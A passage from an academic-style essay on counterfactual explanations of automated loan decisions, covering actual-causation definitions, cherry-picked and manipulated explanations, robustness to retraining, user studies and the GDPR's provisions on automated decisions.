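3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by such a route. An experimenter who sets the barometer's needle to match the air pressure breaks this rule.
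4. The intervention leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for any that X itself affects.

Setting an input to a target model meets these requirements almost automatically. When an auditor types an income of 45 into A's application, A's real salary no longer determines that number. The auditor's reasons for choosing it can't reach the model by any other route, and the debt and the years in the job keep their values. If the decision changes, the new income changed it. (This assumes that the program has no hidden inputs, such as the date, that differ between runs.)

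A bank that changes a model's inputs itself and watches the outputs is running an experiment. In an academic paper on the subject published in June 2023, the philosopher Sam Baron accepts that such tests can identify causes. That January, he had written in an article for the website Stuff that they yield only correlations, so a bank that used them could not tell an applicant that her low income explained the refusal. That would be right if the bank had only collected past decisions, like the analyst who fitted a line to the scores of groups X and Y.

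### Two grounds for one refusal

A true counterfactual that changes one feature therefore names a cause of the model's decision. The but-for test is less reliable when a feature fails it. Applicant B has an income of 45, a debt of 24 and two years in the job.

| Change to B's application | Income − debt ≥ 30? | Debt ≤ 20 or years ≥ 5? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | refuse |
| Income of 54 | yes | no | refuse |
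| Five years in the job | no | yes | refuse |
| Both | yes | yes | approve |

Neither B's income nor B's short time in the job passes the but-for test, since B would still be refused if only one of them changed. But B failed two conditions, and failing either one was enough for a refusal. Income contributed to one failure and time in the job to the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination. B's debt does pass the test, since cutting it to 15 brings approval. A lender that reported only but-for causes would therefore mention the debt but not the income or the time in the job.

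Pre-emption is a related problem in which one cause acts first and stops another from acting. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is also perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but we still want to say that Suzy, not Billy, broke it.

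Programs can work like this too. Suppose the lender's program tests income minus debt first and refuses at once if the result is below 30. It then refuses B without reading B's years in the job.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causes meant to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. An actual cause is something that brought about a particular event, so the definition does not cover general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

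To apply it, one first describes the situation with a set of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. In the 2015 version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while some other variables are held at the values they actually had.
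3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. Without this rule, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

In the bottle example, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy did not throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

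For B, with only the three inputs and the decision as variables, the debt of 24 is a cause by itself. The income of 45 and the two years in the job are not causes individually, but together they are a cause, because changing both brings approval and changing only one does not. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause". He treats lightning and an arsonist's match the same way when either would have been enough to start a forest fire.

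The result changes if we add variables for the program's internal steps. Suppose again that the program tests income minus debt first and stops if the applicant fails. The program never tested the second condition, so that condition did not produce B's refusal. If we hold that fact fixed and raise B's income to 54, the program no longer refuses B. Income is now a cause by itself, and time in the job is not part of any cause. If the program tests the conditions in the opposite order, the two features swap roles.

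| Test applied to B's refusal | Debt of 24 | Income of 45 | Two years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| 2015 definition, inputs and decision only | cause | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| 2015 definition, program tests income − debt first | cause | cause | not a cause |
| 2015 definition, program tests the other condition first | cause | not a cause | cause |

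The step-by-step complaint holds for this kind of claim, because only an account that follows the program's steps can show which condition led to B's refusal. B may not care, since B would have to satisfy both conditions whichever came first. Halpern thinks the description should include variables for the mechanism when we are interested in it.

The earlier versions of the definition also allow other variables to take values they did not actually have. They count B's income as a full cause because it would have made the difference if B had been in the job for five years. This flexibility can go too far. The 2001 version would count A's two years in the job as a cause of A's refusal, even though A's low debt had already satisfied the second condition. That version lets us suppose an income of 60 and a debt of 24, and with those figures the years in the job would have been decisive.

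Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that one can hope at most to show that it is useful. But he proves that in the simplest case, where changing one fact alone would have prevented the outcome, that fact is a cause under all three versions.

The definition can also rank causes. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) discusses a measure called the degree of responsibility. When the inputs do not affect one another, a feature's degree is 1 divided by the number of features in the smallest cause it belongs to. B's debt gets 1, and B's income and time in the job each get ½.

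### Facts that guarantee the decision

The lender could instead tell B which facts were enough for a refusal. B's anchor gave one pair, the debt and the short time in the job. The income of 45 and the debt of 24 were also enough, because the model refuses any applicant with those figures, however long they have been in the job. Each pair guarantees a refusal only if both of its facts are present. Together, the pairs give B both grounds for the decision.

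To reverse the decision, B has to break both guarantees. The debt belongs to both pairs, so changing it can be enough. If the debt stays the same, B has to change the other member of each pair, the income and the years.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test for cases where the but-for test fails: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows that a version of Wright's test agrees with the then-current Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples.

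Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply these ideas to networks that label pictures, treating each pixel as a variable and the label as the outcome. An explanation is a smallest set of pixel values that meets two requirements. The set must be sufficient, so that the network gives the same label whatever the other pixels are, within the range of images under consideration. For necessity, at least one of its pixels must belong to an actual cause of the label. Few sets meet both requirements in every image, so the paper also defines partial explanations, which meet each requirement with a stated probability.

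A picture can have several explanations of this kind. A network might recognize a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Mothilal and colleagues had used a stricter form of the necessity requirement, in which some subset of the explanation must be an actual cause by itself. Chockler and Halpern point out that under this requirement, only the three groups of features together would explain the label. They compare this to an election in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. It seems reasonable to explain the victory by any one of the votes, but under the stricter requirement only all three together explain it.

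Pixels can be sufficient for a label even when the network's confidence in that label is low. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), the network had a confidence of only 0.04 in its label when given the sufficient pixels alone.

Whether a set of facts is sufficient also depends on the cases we consider. Chockler and Halpern discuss a network that looks for brain tumours in scans. Tumours are rare, so the network will output "no tumour" for nearly all scans from the general population, and fixing almost any single pixel would appear to guarantee that output. They suggest considering only patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near certainty. An explanation would then have to cover all the likeliest tumour sites. Similarly, if the lender considered only applicants with incomes below 54, a debt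 of 24 would guarantee a refusal by itself, and B's explanation would omit the other two features.

### Baron's demand for all the causes

The review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) objects that counterfactuals show what to change to get a desired result but do little to explain why the model gave the result it did. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, examines this objection using Woodward's definition of a cause. He assumes that understanding why something happened requires a true belief about what caused it. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, also holds that explanations of algorithms must be causal.

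If a counterfactual changes one input and the decision changes, that input is a cause under Woodward's definition. If the counterfactual changes several inputs, Baron treats them as one combined variable and calls each of them part of a cause. He concludes that counterfactual methods always supply some information about causes but cannot guarantee all of it.

Counterfactual explanations can't guarantee that they name the cause of a decision, because they look for the smallest changes that would alter it. Baron imagines that a bank refuses a loan to a man named Alex, who suspects that his race was the reason. A dishonest bank could choose a distance function that treats any change of race as enormous, so that the nearest counterfactuals involve only income, savings or debt. Every statement Alex received would be true, but he still couldn't tell whether race had affected the decision. That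 matters a great deal if he is deciding whether to contest the refusal, though it may not matter if he only wants advice, since he can't change his race.

Baron therefore wants people to receive two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical changes. B's first list would give the debt as one cause and the income and years in the job as parts of a second cause. The proposal meets a real need but has several difficulties.

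Baron's account of parts of a cause is too broad as it stands. The lender would approve A with an income of 45 and five years in the job. If we combine those two inputs into one variable, changing it reverses the decision, so the years would count as part of a cause of A's refusal. But the years had no effect on the decision, and any other irrelevant feature could be counted in the same way. Halpern's third condition excludes such features. Baron's sample list seems to assume something similar, since its groups of causes do not overlap. Under that condition, a counterfactual that changes several features is not enough to show that each of them mattered. We must also check that no smaller group of those changes would have reversed the decision.

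A complete list may also be impossible to compute. A model with 20 inputs has 1,048,575 groups of inputs, and each group can take many combinations of values. Just over half of those groups include race, so Alex's question is not much easier to answer than the general one. Baron suggests putting the results in a searchable database so nobody has to read them all, but he accepts that researchers have not yet shown that the computation is feasible.

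Whether a counterfactual names a cause also depends on what we hold fixed. Woodward's definition, as Baron gives it, requires the other variables to stay fixed "at some value", which Baron takes to mean their actual values. On that reading, B's income is only part of a cause. If we may instead fix B's years in the job at five, the income is a cause by itself. Baron's reading suits the question of why the lender refused B, while the looser reading suits general questions about the model, such as whether it ever uses race. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) deliberately addresses such general questions.

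Even a full list of causes might not be enough for understanding. Baron accepts that explanation in Woodward's sense also needs a generalization connecting causes to effects. He notes that the philosopher Stefan Buijsman would replace the usual counterfactuals with explanations built on such generalizations. But for a complicated model, such a generalization is likely to be a simplification, with the same risks as a surrogate.

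Baron now leads a research project on methods based on Woodward's theory. According to the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*, the project will include user studies.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

All these causes are inputs to a model. Baron distinguishes them from causes among the facts the inputs describe, as when a person's income affects their savings. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that research on explaining AI uses and interprets counterfactuals differently from research on cause and effect. Anyone who plans to act on a counterfactual needs to know about both kinds of cause.

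A structural causal model represents causes in the world. It has a variable for each relevant fact, and each variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and outside factors. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose that A would use a quarter of any extra income to pay off debt. In thousands of pounds, the equation for A's debt is

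debt = U − 0.25 × income,

where U stands for everything else that affects the debt. A has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, so U is 25. If A's income rises to 44, the debt falls to 25 − 11 = 14. The difference is then 30, and the lender approves the loan. A needs only £4,000 more, although the nearest counterfactual that changes income alone asks for £5,000. That counterfactual is still true of an application in which the debt stays at 15. The equation also works in only one direction. Paying off debt does not raise A's income, so A would still have to pay off the full £5,000 if the income stayed the same.

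Connections between features can also make a true counterfactual useless. Applicant C has an income of 50, a debt of 24 and six years in the job. The lender refuses C because 50 − 24 is 26, and it would approve the same application with an income of 54. But if C can earn that much only by changing employers, the years in the job reset to zero. C then fails the second condition because the debt is above 20, and the lender refuses again.

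Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera pointed out in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that the nearest counterfactual assumes people can change each feature separately. When changing one feature affects others, a person who acts on the counterfactual may not get the decision they want, or may do more than they needed to. Karimi et al. proposed using a structural causal model to find the least demanding actions that would change the decision, instead of searching for the nearest altered input.

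That search requires the right equations, and data alone may not be enough to find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two systems of equations that imply the same correlations but predict different effects from an intervention. For example, the lender's records may show that people with higher incomes owe less. This could be because extra income reduces debt, or because careful people tend to earn more and borrow less. In the second case, a pay rise would not reduce A's debt.

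Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that explanations meant to guide action have to be causal. But the lender need not supply all the causal knowledge, because A probably knows better what else a pay rise would change.

### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists often explain a model because they want to understand the thing it predicts. Sullivan separates two questions, how an explanation represents a model and how the model represents the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use three cases to argue that good answers to both do not together explain how the world works. Reliability means that the model's predictions match real outcomes. Faithfulness, in their sense, means that the explanation correctly describes what the model relies on or computes. Neither requires the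 model to work the way the phenomenon does.

In the first, researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from the original sources, and explanation methods correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different places. The networks lost about half their performance on images from other hospitals.

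Data from more hospitals would not always expose such a mistake. In the second case, technicians everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones, so a network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease will make the same predictions on every available image. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need an image, real or edited, of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They would have to know enough about X-rays to look for that.

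The third case is a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input. Oh and Jin say that it could still reach the right results by a different internal route, just as two programs can make all the lender's decisions by different steps. Their argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, but they also include counterfactual relations in the "structure" that such a model cannot reveal, which seems too strong. If a model gave the right outcome even for inputs that researchers had set by intervening in the world, its counterfactuals about those inputs would be true of the world too, whatever its internal steps.

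Scientists seldom know that a model is right about interventions. They usually know that it matched the cases they observed, but checking what it implies about interventions takes experiments or other evidence from outside the model, which Oh and Jin recommend. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing if it fits with such evidence. A lender might find that its network relies heavily on years in the job. To learn whether staying in a job makes people more likely to repay, the lender would have to study borrowers.

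## Can true counterfactuals mislead the people who receive them?

A refused loan applicant usually hears only one or two of the counterfactuals that are true of their case, and the lender normally chooses which ones. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied a common type of black-box model to German Credit, a standard dataset that describes loan applicants by 20 features. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

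*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a true counterfactual that misleads. Bob's model makes loan decisions from income, gender and years worked. It refuses Alice, and Bob tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But the model would also have approved her first application if it had listed her as a man, and Bob did not tell her this. Everything he said was true and his advice worked, so Alice would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

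### Choices that an honest lender has to make

Lenders without Bob's motives also have to choose what to include in an explanation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that people make when they expect a short list of features to be useful.

1. Changing a feature corresponds to an obvious action. In fact, someone can raise their income by changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and these take different amounts of time. Suppose either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job would be enough. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait.
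2. The training data show which changes are equally large. One lender's data may equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard a particular person would find each change.
3. The features matter only for this decision. A person who wants a new job for its health insurance would pay a high price for following advice to stay put.
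4. The model is stable, always rewards further movement in the recommended direction, and gives only yes-or-no answers. A model might prefer people with two to four years in their job to people with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who learns how to get an expensive loan may not realize that a cheaper one was possible.

When these assumptions fail, the statement about the model is still true, but the recipient may draw a false conclusion from it. Barocas and colleagues describe a woman who follows advice to raise her income and reduce her debt. She may run into applicant C's problem if she changes career in the process, because nobody told her that years in the job also count.

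A lender could give better advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans. But Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. Even then, the lender could serve its own interests by aiming a counterfactual at the interest rate that earns it the most.

Selecting explanations for usefulness can also hide discrimination unintentionally. A method designed to give advice leaves out race and gender because people can't act on them, even if one of them made the biggest difference to the decision. Sullivan accepts such omissions if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice, not its reasons. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), written with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she argues that the trend towards actionable explanations creates ethical problems and that explanations should aim at understanding instead.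 The name recalls "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want. An explainer can similarly generate many explanations and show people only the agreeable ones.

### Can an outsider detect cherry-picking?

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a selection rule. The provider fixes its models, its search methods, and a score that ranks the resulting counterfactuals and breaks ties. Reporting any counterfactual other than the top-ranked one is cherry-picking.

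In their example, a model refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. It would approve all five of these altered applications:

| Altered application | Features changed | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Income 28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
| Income 30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Income 26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Income 35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
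| Income 30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

A provider whose rule is to change as few features as possible must report the application with an income of 28,000, which mentions gender. But it could look through the list, pick the application with an income of 26,000, and then announce that its rule is to minimize distance. That application has the smallest distance by a narrow margin. Both rules are standard, so an auditor who knows only the announced one would find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this trick "omittance".

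One experiment tested how well an auditor could catch a provider that secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. It used a dataset of census records called Adult, a forest of decision trees and a version of DiCE that changes features at random. The provider ran the search with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The auditor had the provider's code and seeds and could rerun everything.

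When the provider claimed to report the closest answer, the auditor could see that some reported answers were not the closest. When the provider claimed to report the answer with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy for the first ten people but, after checking 100, found eight whose explanations broke that rule.

A ban on changing sensitive features is harder to detect for an auditor who doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the seed used to train the model and the seed used for the search, 50 times each, with and without the ban. They averaged each run over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the search changed fewer features with the ban than without it, although a ban might be expected to force more changes. This version of DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so chance in the search could matter more than the ban. Differences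 between versions of DiCE were even larger.

An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible if nothing restricts the possible models, methods and ranking rules. A restriction can help in special cases. For example, if a lender says its model is linear, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps one gender and hurts the other, the lender has not described its procedure truthfully.

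These experiments cover one dataset and one family of search methods, so honest and selective runs may overlap less elsewhere. They also address whether Bob broke his own rule, which an auditor can determine only by reconstructing what Bob might have seen. Alice would care most about the effect of her recorded gender, which is easier to test because it takes only one run of the model.

The definition also depends on having a good rule. A lender that openly ranked every counterfactual involving gender last, and followed that ranking, would not be cherry-picking under this definition. Hinns and colleagues assume that the rule is sound and say that what makes it sound depends on the task.

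### Models designed to pass an inspection

Bob selected from the explanations of an ordinary model. A lender could also build its model so that explanations of it look harmless.

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this difference. The classifiers use only a sensitive feature, such as race, when an input looks real and switch to a harmless feature when it looks artificial, so LIME and SHAP mostly detect the harmless behaviour.

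| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Cases where LIME ranked the harmless feature first | Cases where SHAP did not rank the sensitive feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities | share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, 1,000 applicants | gender | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as an openly biased classifier in every test case. Those designed to fool SHAP agreed with the biased classifier in only 75% to 91% of cases, so fooling SHAP meant giving up some of the bias. SHAP was also harder to fool when the attack used two harmless features instead of one. On the COMPAS data, the two-feature attack kept SHAP from ranking the sensitive feature first in only 67% of cases.

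The experiment shows that such deception is possible, not that any lender practises it. It also suggests that auditors who test for bias by changing an applicant's race or gender should try to choose cases where the altered application matches a real applicant's data. A model may treat an altered application as artificial, but it can't distinguish it from a real one with exactly the same data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP.

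Some counterfactual searches have a different weakness: they improve an answer in small steps and can get stuck at a local minimum. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) studied such searches, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method, in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They trained networks on which the search usually stops at a counterfactual far from the applicant's data, whichever group the applicant belongs to. If the model's owner slightly alters a favoured applicant's data before starting the search, it stops at a much closer one. In one illustration, the alteration changes a man's age by half a year.

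An auditor comparing the two groups would see little wrong. For one network trained on the crime data, the average size of the change needed to reverse an unfavourable prediction was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the small alteration, the figure for the other communities fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. Across both datasets and all four search methods, the alteration reduced the change needed by a factor of 1.8 to 20. The manipulated networks were at most about three percentage points less accurate than normal ones.

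The distant counterfactuals can still be true, since the model may well approve those inputs. The deception is the suggestion that no easier change would work, which a search in small steps can't establish. Exact methods such as MACE don't search this way, and Slack and colleagues want more methods that can guarantee the best answer.

They also tested some simpler defences. When the search began from a randomly altered version of the applicant's data, the owner could reduce the required change by a factor of only 1.2, and its network became less accurate. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also helped, though the smaller networks were less accurate. The attack assumes that the owner knows which search method the auditor will use, which may often be the case because regulators tend to publish their tests.

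### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging her own company's model wants the most revealing explanation, whereas a bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision would prefer one that is hard to contest.

"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" argues that a bank can usually find an explanation that suits its interests. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider can't show that the bank reported the wrong one. The bank also controls the explanation method, its settings and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. For methods such as SHAP, it chooses the comparison data as well, and each of these choices can look reasonable.

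Choosing between two good models can greatly change the explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals for a typical applicant also worked for another model. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a forest with a similar error rate had none.

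Bordt and colleagues then consider an outside examiner, who must be able to run the model just to check whether the bank's explanations match its decisions. But an examiner who can run the model can also test it directly for discrimination, which makes the bank's explanations redundant.

The argument is a good reason not to let the bank choose the tests, but a weaker objection to counterfactuals. An examiner who changes Alice's gender and reruns the model produces a counterfactual. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but say that what matters is who designs them. Some claims can also be true or false despite the lack of a single true reason for a decision. For example, the lender either would or would not have approved applicant A with an income of £45,000.

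The people who give and receive explanations sometimes share some interests. A lender has some reason to give applicants advice that works, because it gains customers when they qualify. It has much less reason to volunteer evidence of discrimination. Bordt and colleagues also note that people have more reason to be truthful when they will deal with each other again, because they can lose the other person's trust. Many applicants, however, deal with a lender only once.

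Other parties may also have an interest in which explanation people receive. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* describes a platform that would combine explanations with targeted advertising, which its subtitle calls "a double-edged sword". On such a platform, a company that sells training courses might prefer applicants to hear about their qualifications instead of their debts.

### Limiting the lender's choice

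Independent access to the model is the most direct safeguard because it lets someone other than the lender decide what to test. The lender has to answer as many queries as the examiner needs, using the same model it uses for decisions, but no one has to reveal the model's code.

A fixed selection rule helps people who have no such access. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers publish all their settings, random seeds and computing limits. If a method involves randomness, they suggest requiring providers to declare the seeds in advance or combine results from several. They also want each industry to agree on methods and ranking rules, so that a bank couldn't choose a convenient rule after seeing the results. The rule also has to specify the type of counterfactual, because Amgoud and Cooper distinguish explanations that give necessary reasons from those that give sufficient ones.

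An auditor who reproduces an explanation shows only that the declared procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other procedures first without disclosing them. Declaring the procedure before running the search would remove much of this freedom.

Giving several explanations, as Wachter and colleagues often recommend, makes it harder to hide a particular one. But the lender still chooses the set, and Bob could have given Alice five counterfactuals without mentioning gender. Barocas and colleagues point out that a large enough set, or a tool that lets applicants test changes themselves, could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. Lenders worried about trade secrets will resist providing either.

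Barocas and colleagues also suggest a legal duty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, requiring lenders to act in applicants' best interests when explaining decisions. At the very least, they want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also want researchers to study what people do after receiving an explanation, for example by following applicants who were refused and later succeeded.

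### When the lender retrains its model

An applicant may need months or years to act on a counterfactual, and the model may change in the meantime. Suppose the lender tells A that an income of 45 would have been enough, then retrains its model during a recession. The new model requires income minus debt to be at least 33 instead of 30. A returns with an income of 45 and a debt of 15, and the lender refuses again. The original statement is still true of the old model but not of the new one.

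Lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change, and explanations can contribute to that change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants follow the advice in their explanations, they alter the data on which the lender later refits its model. The new model may then refuse applicants who followed that advice.

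For example, suppose the lender advises many people to reduce their debts to 15, and some do so by borrowing from relatives. Their recorded debts fall, but they are no more likely to repay the loan. The lender then sees more defaults among people with debts of 15, and retraining the model produces a stricter limit. If the applicants had become safer borrowers, the lender would have had less reason to tighten its rule.

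Some methods look for counterfactuals that will survive retraining. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for a change that works even under the least favourable model within a chosen distance of the current one. Suppose that retraining could change the weights on A's income and debt by up to 5% each, while the threshold stays at 30. In the worst case, income counts for 0.95 and debt for 1.05, so A needs

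0.95 × income − 1.05 × 15 ≥ 30,

which means an income of about £48,200. That is £3,200 more than the current model requires. If a recession then leads the lender to raise the threshold to 35, A could still be refused, because the method allowed only for changes in the weights.

For neural networks, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, show how to check that a counterfactual remains valid for every network whose parameters stay within given bounds. These bounds are hard to choose because retraining can change a network's parameters a lot while barely changing its decisions. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore limit how much the predictions on realistic inputs may change, rather than the parameters, and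 their guarantee holds with high probability. Methods of this kind cannot guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid if the model changes more than they assume.

A lender can avoid the problem by promising to honor its counterfactuals. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and her co-authors proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a commitment, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. Because the lender would then bear the risk of retraining the model, it would probably want to set an expiry date on the commitment and might choose more cautious counterfactuals.

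### Do people understand the model better?

Critics expect explanations to give people false confidence, while defenders expect them to improve understanding. To test who is right, researchers have to separately measure how well people predict a model's outputs and how well they feel they understand the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Some tests used new inputs, and others used altered versions of inputs the participants had already seen. They compared LIME, anchors, a method that shows inputs on the way to the decision boundary, a method based on typical examples, and a combination of all four. They found clear benefits only from LIME on tabular data and from typical examples when people predicted the effects of altering an input. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not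 predict how much the explanations helped them.

More information about a model can even make people worse at using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its answer. Those who saw a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made people less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Sullivan cites this work to support her warning about giving people several explanations at once, but the experiments varied how much of the model people could see, not how many explanations they received.

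In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some volunteers saw counterfactual explanations, some saw causal ones that gave the reason for the decision, and some saw descriptions that explained nothing. Counterfactuals improved predictions compared with no explanation, but no more than causal explanations did. Yet the volunteers found the counterfactuals more satisfying than the causal explanations and trusted them more.

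Defenders can cite the improvement over no explanation as evidence of real understanding, but critics can reply that the extra satisfaction came with no extra accuracy. The improvement also may not carry over to a large credit model, because the system tested had a few familiar features, such as how much someone had drunk.

People may also fail to notice when one type of counterfactual helps them less than another. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), beginners played a game in which they learned how to feed imaginary creatures. Players given counterfactuals restricted to realistic cases did worse than players given the closest ones, but the two groups reported similar experiences. This complicates the case for methods such as FACE, which keep counterfactuals close to real data, because counterfactuals that are safer to act on may teach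 people less about the model.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed SHAP explanations to people without technical training. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. This supports the critics' prediction for feature scores, but the study didn't include counterfactuals.

Tešić and Hahn (2022) provide better evidence that true counterfactuals can create false beliefs. Their paper, *Can Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems' Predictions Skew Lay Users' Causal Intuitions about the World?*, reports two experiments with 364 people in total. After reading counterfactual explanations of a system's predictions, people were more likely to believe that the features it used were causes in the real world. The explanations didn't justify that belief, because a system can predict well from correlations alone. The effect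 became weaker when the researchers pointed this out. A lender could add a similar warning in one sentence.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How Do I Fool You?*, gave domain experts misleading explanations of a model for bail decisions. The explanations closely matched the model's predictions but left out features that mattered, such as race, and they led experts to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. Those explanations came from a surrogate model, whereas Bob's explanation to Alice was true of the model itself, so she would have even less reason to doubt it.

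## Does the law ask for counterfactuals or for the actual procedure?

If Bob's company operated in the European Union, Alice could have demanded more information than he chose to give her. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

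Article 15(1)(h) also lets anyone subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the articles and doesn't create rights by itself.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, and that such a right would cover few cases even if it existed. They wanted companies to offer counterfactuals anyway, for both favorable and unfavorable decisions, even when a human took part or the effects were small. They argued that this would help applicants understand, contest and change decisions better than the GDPR did, without anyone having to look inside the model. Companies would also have less reason to object, because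 a counterfactual reveals few trade secrets.

Their proposal covers more decisions than the GDPR does. Whether it also provides what the GDPR requires for each decision depends on what "the logic involved" means.

### A phone contract in Vienna

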